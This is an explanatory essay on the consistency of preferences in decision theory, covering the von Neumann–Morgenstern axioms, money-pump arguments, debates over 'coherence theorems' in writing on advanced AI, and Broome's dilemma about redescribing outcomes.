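# Consistency, simplicity and continuity in what an agent values

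## What it means for preferences and utility functions to be consistent

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anyone able to deliberate and act, usually a single person. The agent ranks its options, and decision theorists propose standards of consistency for that ranking. An agent that meets the usual standards behaves as if it had assigned every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest utility on average. The standards restrict only how preferences fit together, so a person with very strange values can still meet them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person can be irrational.

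David Hume gave the best-known argument that preferences cannot themselves go against reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he held that he could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason, and that he could likewise choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. He was arguing against the belief that reason and passion compete for control of the mind and that reason should win. Mattey, in his notes on that section, traces the belief back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

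Hume's case rests on the claim that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world. A man's anger no more represents a fact than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. Since only something that represents the world can conflict with truth, a passion can go wrong only through a belief that accompanies it. Hume allowed two ways for this to happen. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that does not exist, or may choose means that will not achieve their end. Even then, he insisted, the judgement is at fault rather than the passion.

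The second of these errors depends on a distinction between valuing something as a means (instrumental value) and valuing it for its own sake (final value). Hume observed that a person who performs an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it will not work. The two kinds of value can look alike to an observer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend, wants to save as many lives as possible and does not care about money. If Robert succeeds, he will accept every option below some price per life, say $500,000, and refuse more expensive ones, apart from complications with very large purchases. An observer could infer a dollar value of life from his accounts, although a dollar matters to Robert only for the lives it could save elsewhere. Hume's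 thesis concerns final values. Robert may be wrong about what a dialysis machine will achieve, but on Hume's view it cannot be an error of reason for him to care about lives, or to care about something else instead.

### Preferences and the four axioms

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options in pairs. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead regard a preference as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and take this judgement to explain the choice.

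A preference in this sense comes after the agent has weighed everything it cares about, so conflicting desires don't by themselves make its preferences inconsistent. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who gets out of bed because a sense of duty outweighs the desire to stay there. Despite the conflicting desires, the result is a single preference for getting up. This person's preferences would be inconsistent only if several of them didn't fit together, for example if they preferred getting up to lying in, lying in to phoning with an excuse, and phoning with an excuse to getting up.

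In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for a whole set of preferences to be consistent. The conditions cover lotteries as well as sure outcomes. The expression pA + (1−p)C denotes a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The options A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

The first axiom is completeness, by which the agent ranks any two options or holds them equally good:

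For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a person who has no preference between an apple and an orange but is not indifferent between them either. Unlike indifference, such a gap in preference can persist when one option becomes slightly worse. If the apple cost a penny, an indifferent person would prefer the orange, but a person with a gap may well still have no preference.

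Transitivity links three options:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one. This violates transitivity, which requires her to rank one lump at least as high as three.

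The third axiom, independence, applies when the agent mixes two options with the same third option in the same proportion. The mixing should leave their ranking unchanged:

For any lottery C and any probability p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now she risks getting nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each option, which turns the certain $1 million into a two-in-three chance and the even chance of $3 million into a one-in-three chance. Her ranking reverses between the two pairs, which violates independence.

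Last comes probability continuity:

If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the continuity axiom requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Let C be death, B an ordinary day and A the same day with $10 more. Many people say they would not risk death for $10 at any odds, and some philosophers reject the axiom for this sort of reason. Yet the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

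### Building a utility function by hand

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to put them in order, and any numbers that rise with that order will represent the preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 0 and −8. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto thought utility could never mean more than this ordering.

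Utility numbers that show only the order of an agent's preferences are useless for judging risks. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only order matters, we can replace the 5 with a 10. The second average is then 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though the agent's preferences among the outcomes are the same.

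Frank Ramsey saw a way round the difficulty in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later published a simpler version. They used the agent's attitude to lotteries as a measuring rod. Take three holidays, of which A is the agent's favourite, C the least liked and B somewhere between. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and vary the odds until it no longer minds which it gets. Suppose that this happens when the gamble gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The gamble's expected utility, meaning the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities, is

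0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

so u(B) = 0.7. Had the agent been satisfied with a 10% chance of A, B would have scored 0.1, barely better than the worst holiday.

The same method works for outcomes outside the original range. If the agent is indifferent between getting A for sure and a gamble with equal chances of C and a holiday D that is better than A, then half of u(D) must equal 1, so u(D) = 2.

The scale also applies to gambles the agent has never considered. A gamble that gives A with a 20% chance, B with 60% and C with 20% has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0 = 0.62, which is less than 0.7, so the agent should prefer B for certain. The axioms imply this preference. The agent holds B exactly as good as the 70–30 gamble between A and C, so by independence it may replace B with that gamble inside the larger one. The total chance of A is then 20% plus 70% of 60%, or 62%, and C takes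 the remaining 38%. This is worse than B for certain, which is as good as a 70% chance of A. Probability continuity guarantees that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, completeness ensures that the agent can compare the two, and transitivity allows the comparisons to be combined. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the final chances, not about how many stages a lottery has. Schwarz lists this as a separate axiom, while other writers treat it as part of the technical background.

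The choice of 1 and 0 as the utilities of the best and worst holidays was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 2, A, B and C score 12, 9 and 2. The 70–30 gamble now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, still equal to B's. In general, if u′ = au + b with a greater than zero, the expected utility of every lottery also becomes a times its old value plus b, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the order of the lotteries does not change. A negative a would reverse the order. Squaring the original utilities would keep the holidays in order but give B 0.49 and the gamble 0.7, which would misrepresent an agent who is indifferent between them.

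Schwarz compares utility with temperature as people measured it before the nineteenth century. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. The same is true of "twice as good". Ratios between differences don't depend on the scale. On both utility scales above, the step from B up to A is three sevenths of the step from C up to B. We also can't use the numbers to compare people. Two travellers may both score the holidays 1, 0.7 and 0 even though one would love A and the other just finds it the least bad option.

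The general result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem. For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that

L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M,

and any two functions that do this job differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift.

### Where inconsistency lies

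A utility function cannot, strictly speaking, be inconsistent, because it gives each outcome one number and numbers are ordered. Consistency is a constraint on the preferences that the function is meant to represent. Yudkowsky supposes that he prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number for onions would have to be greater than the number for mushrooms and also less than it. He could repair the cycle with any of six strict orderings of the toppings, and since all six are consistent, consistency doesn't determine which one he should choose.

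The theorem also holds in the other direction, so any numbers assigned to outcomes generate preferences that satisfy the axioms. Hume's man can assign 1 to an intact world and an unscratched finger, 0.6 to the destruction of the world and 0 to the scratch. He will then be indifferent between the certain destruction of the world and a gamble with a 60% chance of no harm and a 40% chance of a scratch. He can evaluate every other risk in the same way without violating an axiom, and so can someone who minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays.

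Philosophers distinguish structural rationality from substantive rationality. Structural rationality is the fit of an agent's attitudes with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike. We can see that she is irrational without knowing whether she has any good reason to go shopping. Substantive rationality is having attitudes that good reasons support, whatever else the agent thinks or wants. In *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, Fogal and Worsnip describe the first as coherence and the second as reasonableness, and argue that the difference between them is deep, though others doubt this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are structural requirements. If Hume's man is irrational, either his fault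 is substantive or there are structural requirements that the axioms omit.

Hume would have rejected the first suggestion, and his argument also seems to apply to the pizza cycle. If passions represent nothing, three of them can hardly contradict one another, so the cycle would seem no more irrational than the preference about the finger. Hume did not discuss cycles, but anyone who calls this one irrational goes beyond him by holding that preferences can be irrational because of how they relate to each other, not only because they rest on false beliefs. That view is easier to accept for those who think of a preference as a judgement about which option is better, since judgements can conflict.

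Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not by itself show that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Schwarz lays out the three premises of the argument people often build on it: rational preferences satisfy the axioms, preferences that satisfy the axioms have a utility function that represents them, and that function measures what the agent really wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the second premise. The first and third need support from elsewhere, and a person who rejects an axiom has made no mathematical mistake.

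Some of these rules can reasonably be rejected. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers conclude that rationality governs the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have one on every question. A common compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent may leave gaps in its preferences if it could fill them without breaking the other rules. Gustafsson defends completeness by weakening what it requires. On his account, an agent has complete preferences if it is disposed to reach a ranking whenever it makes a comparison, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the objection that nobody could hold so many opinions at once, but it does not help with someone who compares two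 options carefully and still cannot rank them.

Larry Temkin and others have criticised transitivity, arguing that different features may matter in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between the next and beauty between the third. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with, and that transitivity is part of what "better" means. His reply persuades only those who already accept that preferences are judgements of betterness. Schwarz notes that the axioms can also be defended without agreement about what "better" means, because an agent who violates them will make patently bad choices in certain series of decisions, such as paying for trades that bring it back to where it began.

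## What inconsistency costs: the money-pump argument

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson retells the first published example of trades that lead an agent back to where it began at a loss. It dates from 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship with a salary of $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now large. She holds contract A when the dean begins to make offers:

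1. She pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays $20 to exchange B for A.

She ends with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can now offer her C again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The agent finds each trade acceptable, yet the series leaves it with less of what it values.

The pump works only if the candidate will pay something for each exchange. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough charge will not reverse the preference. Someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units might have no such margin, but the exploiter could then ask for a small chance of a payment instead. The candidate can also lose something other than money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro,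 in which a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

### An agent who sees the trades coming

An exploiter can cheat even a perfectly rational person if he knows more than she does. The example therefore counts against the candidate's preferences only if she knows in advance everything the dean will offer. A common response is that she would then foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all. *A Deluxe Money Pump* tries to overcome this response.

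In fact she would make one trade and then stop, because she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third offer if she reached it, since she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 less. She prefers C with the smaller loss, so she would refuse. The first offer then amounts to buying C for $20, which she is happy to do. She has paid for something she prefers, and the dean can't get any more money from her.

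*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that defeats this kind of planning, in which a persistent exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. If there are three offers in total, reasoning backwards leads an agent with cyclic preferences to accept all of them and pay for what it already had. This reasoning is weak because it requires the agent to predict what it would do after refusing the first offer. Refusing would have been a mistake, and an agent that has just made a mistake has less reason to trust its own later choices.

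Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness with a pump in which the agent pays at the start. In our example, the dean would announce that he will make up to three offers and end the meeting as soon as the candidate accepts one. First, she may pay $20 and keep A. If she refuses, she may exchange A for B at no charge. If she refuses that too, she may exchange A for C at no charge. If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

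At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So refusing B at the second offer would lead to C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer would therefore lead to B. She prefers A with $20 less to B, so she pays. If she keeps the same preferences when she has slightly more or less money, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

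Every choice that this reasoning recommends ends the meeting, so the candidate never has to rely on her judgement after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would still be rational there and would take C, so she should have taken B at the second offer. Reaching the third offer therefore involves a mistake, and by the same argument, so does reaching the second.

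Paying $20 is the best the candidate can do if she cannot stop her later self from accepting B, and Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences instead, because they prevent her from keeping A without paying.

She might instead resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer she would still prefer C to A, so she would have to choose against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she escapes because her preferences are no longer cyclic. She might also regard a contract she was tricked into paying for as a different outcome from the same contract without the trick, because she cares about not being a victim. Redescribing the outcomes this way would stop the pump, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about the trick for its own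 sake.

### Agents who cannot compare two options

Besides having cyclic preferences, an agent can violate the axioms by having incomplete ones, like the person with a gap in preference between an apple and an orange. Let A be the apple, B the orange, and A-minus the apple with a penny less money. She prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B.

She starts with the apple. An exploiter offers her the orange for it, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse. He then offers to return the apple in exchange for the orange and a penny, and again they give her no reason to refuse. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the apple she started with and one penny less.

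But she does not have to accept both. She can keep the orange, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged one fruit for another. She can make sure of this by following a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up A, she will not take A-minus.

The policy need never make her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she reasons backwards. Suppose she gives up A to reach a choice between X and Y, and the policy then rules out X as worse than A, leaving her with Y although she prefers X. Since Y is worse than X and X is worse than A, Y is also worse than A. But she would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A, so this case cannot arise.

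Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent need not follow a policy of this kind. By the time she chooses between the orange and A-minus, she can no longer have the apple for free, and he thinks only the options still open to her should guide her choice. If she had come by the orange in some other way, taking A-minus would have been acceptable, and he sees no reason why her history should make it irrational. He concludes that her mistake was to accept the first exchange, because giving up the apple could lead to something worse but not to anything she preferred to it.

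An agent who takes this precaution is safe from the two exchanges just described, but Gustafsson constructs another series that exploits the precaution itself. The agent again starts with the apple, and the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. Keep the apple and pay one penny.
2. Keep the apple and pay two pennies.
3. Exchange the apple for the orange.
4. Exchange the apple for the orange and pay one penny.

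If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the apple for free. But she might accept or refuse the fourth, so refusing the third risks paying a penny for the orange when she could have had it for nothing. Refusing the third also cannot lead to anything she prefers to the orange, so she would accept the third. The second offer would then be a choice between the apple with two pennies less and the orange, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the apple and two pennies less, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the apple with one penny less, so she pays the penny as a precaution.

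The policy of never taking something worse than what she has turned down would protect her here too. She could refuse the first offer knowing that she would also refuse the second, because losing two pennies is worse than losing one. Having refused the free orange, she would not pay a penny for it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires agents to stick to their earlier plans whenever they don't prefer to abandon them.

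His objection to such policies shows at most that she may abandon them without being irrational. It does not show that keeping to them would be irrational, since keeping the orange goes against none of her preferences. And if she is certain that she will keep the orange, giving up the apple carries no risk. Gustafsson replies that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, and that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what she expects to do. But he also allows that it may depend on what the agent believes about those later choices. An agent who can predict that she will follow the policy therefore seems not to need the precaution, and without it the four offers do not force her to pay.

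### From avoiding cycles to transitivity

This dispute matters because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and his arguments for independence and probability continuity rely on both completeness and transitivity. He describes the one for continuity as only "almost" a money-pump argument. The pump against cycles does not establish transitivity by itself, because preferences can be intransitive without forming a cycle of strict preferences. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar strictly prefers three lumps to one but is otherwise indifferent, so an exploiter cannot use that pump on her.

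Small prices can turn her preferences into a cycle. Suppose coffee with one lump of sugar is free, coffee with two costs a cent and coffee with three costs two cents. She prefers the free cup to the one-cent cup because they taste the same to her and the free one is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers the one-cent cup to the two-cent cup. But she prefers the two-cent cup to the free one, because she can taste the difference and likes the extra sugar enough to pay two cents for it. An exploiter can use this cycle to turn her into a money pump.

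This construction assumes that any price, however small, breaks a tie, and Gustafsson concedes that the assumption is a special case of transitivity. Someone who rejects transitivity might prefer a free trip to Boston to one that costs a dollar, yet be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and either of them. Gustafsson replies that this indifference behaves exactly like a gap in preference, so the four-offer series would work on this traveller too, but that reply is only as strong as the argument for completeness.

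He also offers a construction that does without prices. Let the coffee drinker choose among three gambles on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag, where each colour has some chance of coming up:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If the ball is red, gamble 1 gives her something she prefers to the result of gamble 2, and if it is green or blue, she likes the two results equally. So it seems she should prefer gamble 1. In the same way, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 if the ball is blue and equally good otherwise, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 if it is green and equally good otherwise. She therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which is a cycle. The construction assumes that an agent should prefer a gamble that is never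 worse than another and is sometimes better. Someone who doubts transitivity can accept this principle more easily than transitivity itself. But the argument covers only agents who can compare the options.

An agent with gaps in his preferences can also behave strangely without being open to a money pump. Suppose he prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. If he were offered A or C for free, with no later trades, he might take C. Now suppose that A costs a penny, and that if he takes C he can then pay a penny to exchange it for B and another penny to exchange B for A. He foresees that he would make both exchanges and end up with A for two pennies, so he buys A for one. He has paid a penny to avoid having further options, although he could have taken C and turned down the later offers. His preferences look irrational, but the money-pump argument does not show that they are, because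 nothing he could have had was strictly better than what he got.

### Whether any theorem forbids incoherence

Some writers on advanced AI go further than Gustafsson and claim that there are "coherence theorems" showing that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky makes this connection in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he names Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples. He adds that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

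None of the theorems usually cited establishes the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, and does not concern trades or losses. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, it shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that they must be.

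Defenders of coherence theorems have replied that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. They argue that an exploiter can lead an agent with cyclic preferences around the cycle, and that where an agent has a gap in its preferences, the exploiter can trade in whichever direction suits him, since the agent has no reason to object. The first argument rules out cycles, but that does not establish transitivity, as the coffee drinker shows. The second treats an agent with a gap as if it would accept any trade, but an agent that refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down does have a reason to object.

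Another defence is that every theorem has assumptions, and people often leave some out when they state it in ordinary words. On this view, the complete class theorem is a coherence theorem with completeness among its conditions. That is a fair point about how to use the phrase "coherence theorem", but the disagreement is then about whether agents must have complete preferences, which the theorem cannot settle.

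Defenders have also asked for an example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and have compared agents without preferences to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they want nothing. The person with the apple and the orange is a better example than a rock, which can be described as indifferent between all outcomes and therefore as having complete preferences. Offered only the orange and A-minus, she might take A-minus. Offered only the apple and the orange, she might take the orange. A utility function that represented both choices would have to rank A-minus at least as high as the orange and the orange at least as high as the apple, but she prefers the apple to A-minus.

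Neither choice is dominated, but if she faced the two choices one after the other, she would end up with A-minus and an orange when she could have had an apple and an orange for free. To avoid this, she would have to remember everything she had ever turned down and apply her policy to all of it. Agents with gaps in their preferences can therefore avoid dominated strategies, but doing so may take them more effort than it takes an agent with a utility function.

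### Irrationality or practical risk

Even if a money pump works perfectly, it may show only that certain preferences are risky to have. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to decide when one's values may change, Pettigrew (2018) denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. People seldom meet a dean with three contracts, and cyclic preferences seem to pose no risk to someone who is sure they never will.

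Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences rests on two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He defends the second principle by saying that there is no luck in rationality, so whether you are rational cannot depend on whom you happen to meet. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm. Anyone who thinks of rationality as a tool for getting what one wants in the world as it is can reject the second principle, and will then see the money pump only as a warning about an unlikely danger.

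Some philosophers object that exploitation cannot be a sign of irrationality, because it could happen to anyone. In one example, an agent receives an endless series of offers. Each adds to the agent's money, but an agent who accepts them all must return everything gained and pay a penalty. Even an agent with impeccable preferences seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to end up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer. An agent who expected to accept all the later offers would see that accepting the first led to a loss, and would refuse it.

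Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there are incentives for agents to become coherent. She writes about advanced AI but thinks the incentives apply to any agent. An agent has a reason to change its preferences if it notices that they make it lose something it values. People who design or select agents have a reason to make them coherent, and coherent agents have an advantage when competing with incoherent ones. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than for the original membership, and cannot attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently in each comparison,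 it has a reason to change.

On this account, an agent is not guaranteed to become coherent. Grace says the strength of the pressure is unknown, and observes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. They still make choices that violate independence. Her view assumes less than Gustafsson's, since an agent can be under pressure to become coherent even if rationality doesn't require it. Exploiters also matter less on her view, because an agent can waste its own time and money without anyone's help.

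Grace adds in a note that it is not clear whether a truly incoherent agent should want to become coherent, by its own standards. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She can buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, and by her own standards neither exchange makes her worse off. An observer will say that she has lost a dollar. But if she accepts everything her preferences imply, she is indifferent between having the dollar and not having it, and by repeating the exchanges she can reach the same conclusion about any sum. She then seems to have no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

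Real people rarely accept everything their preferences imply. The woman with the apples presumably also prefers more money to less when she compares the sums directly, which gives her a reason to object to the loss. The candidate in the dean's office likewise prefers a contract without a $20 charge to the same contract with one. But these preferences conflict with their other preferences, and the conflict does not show which ones they should revise. The candidate could object to the loss that the exchanges led to, or accept it because each exchange was an improvement. Grace guesses that incoherent agents often do want to reform in practice, but this prediction about their behavior leaves open whether they have a reason to reform.

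An agent that does decide to reform still has to choose which coherent preferences to adopt. In Yudkowsky's pizza example, he is about to receive a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onions and onions for mushrooms, both for free, and ends up with the mushroom slice and a penny poorer. Any of the six strict orderings of the toppings would have saved him the penny. If ties are allowed, there are thirteen consistent orderings, including complete indifference.

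Three of the six strict orderings reverse only one of his original preferences, and the other three reverse two. Someone who wanted to change as little as possible would choose from the first three, but each of those puts a different topping first, and the money-pump argument doesn't require changing as little as possible. It gives him a reason to break the circle, but not to prefer pineapple to mushrooms.

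## How redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour consistent

Yudkowsky had to reverse at least one preference to repair his pizza cycle, but a cycle can also disappear without any change in what the agent chooses, if we describe the options more finely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering and staying home over Rome, but he chooses mountaineering over staying home. His preferences seem to form a cycle, and a travel agent could charge him for one change of plan after another.

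Maurice replies that this description leaves out something he cares about. If he stays at home when he could have gone to the mountains, he will look like a coward. Nobody will think him a coward for staying at home when the alternative was Rome. He therefore sees two ways of staying at home, and ranks four outcomes from best to worst:

1. Home after turning down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home after turning down the mountains

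All three of his choices agree with this ranking, which contains no cycle. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent it.

Redescribing outcomes is often plainly right. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But you take the small apple over the large one, because it would be rude to leave your host the small one. Your preferences are consistent once the outcomes include what your host gets. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back has less money and is where they started, but as Grace observes, the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to go to Paris for a while and then come home.

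Redescribing outcomes can also remove violations of independence, such as that of the woman in Gustafsson's example, who preferred $1 million to a chance of $3 million only when the million was certain. Suppose getting nothing is worse for her if she turned down a certain million, because she will blame herself. Let $3 million have a utility of 2.5, $1 million 1, nothing 0, and nothing with self-blame −1. The certain million then has an expected utility of 1, while the even chance of $3 million has 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.75. In the other pair, where neither option is certain, the one-in-three chance of $3 million has an expected utility of about 0.83 and the two-in-three chance of $1 million about 0.67, so both of her choices maximise expected utility.

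### Including the whole history

Maurice's explanation is believable, but redescribing the outcomes would work just as well if he had none. We can describe every outcome by what he took and what he turned down. His three choices then involve six outcomes, such as "home rather than Rome" and "Rome rather than home", and each appears in only one choice. If we assign a utility of 1 to the three outcomes he picks and 0 to the three he refuses, his choices maximise utility. If he had chosen the other way each time, we could have swapped the numbers. If he changes his mind between Monday and Tuesday, we can add the day to the description.

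At the limit, an outcome includes everything that has happened so far. Let h be the history up to some moment and a an action the agent could take next. We can define

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step and can never score more, so its behaviour maximises the total. But if an unusual action would let the agent survive for longer, it might give up a point now to collect more later. We can prevent this by giving it 0 at every step after it first departs from its actual behaviour.

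The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. He was responding to people who expected advanced AI to pursue goals because rational agents maximise expected utility. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an agent maximises one does not rule out any behaviour. Grace explains his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature would be a perfect maximiser of expected utility if it wanted to make exactly the right twitch in each situation, regardless of the consequences. The same would be true if it wanted the universe to unfold exactly as it is unfolding, twitches included, or if it were indifferent between all outcomes.

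The axioms rule out more behaviour if each outcome describes the world only at a single moment, because the same outcome can then appear in many different choices. But people care about things that such a description omits, such as whether they have kept a promise. Some reasonable people would therefore look inconsistent if outcomes left out the past, but everyone would look consistent if outcomes included all of it.

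### Broome's dilemma

Redescribing outcomes creates a problem for followers of Hume. A moderate Humean believes that rationality allows any preferences that are consistent with each other, while an extreme Humean believes that it allows any preferences at all. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that the moderate Humean has to accept whatever the extreme Humean accepts, because transitivity excludes no pattern of choices if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like.

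Avoiding this requires a limit on redescription, and Mamou sets out the two that Broome proposed. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is not rational for Maurice to care what he turned down, staying at home is the same outcome whatever the alternative was, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

Broome instead proposes that rationality requires indifference between outcomes whose difference does not justify a preference. Maurice may still distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but if what he turned down does not justify a preference, he must value both ways of staying at home equally. He prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home after turning down the mountains, so his preferences are again inconsistent.

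Under both proposals, transitivity rules out some patterns of preference, but only if we judge which differences are worth caring about. Looking like a coward may be one such difference, and Broome did not begin by assuming that Maurice was irrational. A Humean cannot make such judgements, because that would mean condemning a preference for its content rather than for its conflict with other preferences. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

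Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show which differences it is irrational to care about. Someone could accept that there are rational requirements of indifference and still deny that they forbid caring whether a pain comes on a Tuesday.

### Letting the agent decide

Broome's conclusion concerns practical preferences, which are preferences between options someone could choose between. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains, because what he turns down depends on what else is on offer. He may still prefer one to the other, and transitivity applies to that preference too.

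The philosopher James Dreier used this point to defend moderate Humeans. Suppose Maurice tells us that, whichever option he takes, he does not care which one he turned down. Then he is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and likewise for going to Rome and going mountaineering. These indifferences and his three choices together form a cycle. He is therefore inconsistent by his own standards, and we did not have to decide which differences he ought to care about.

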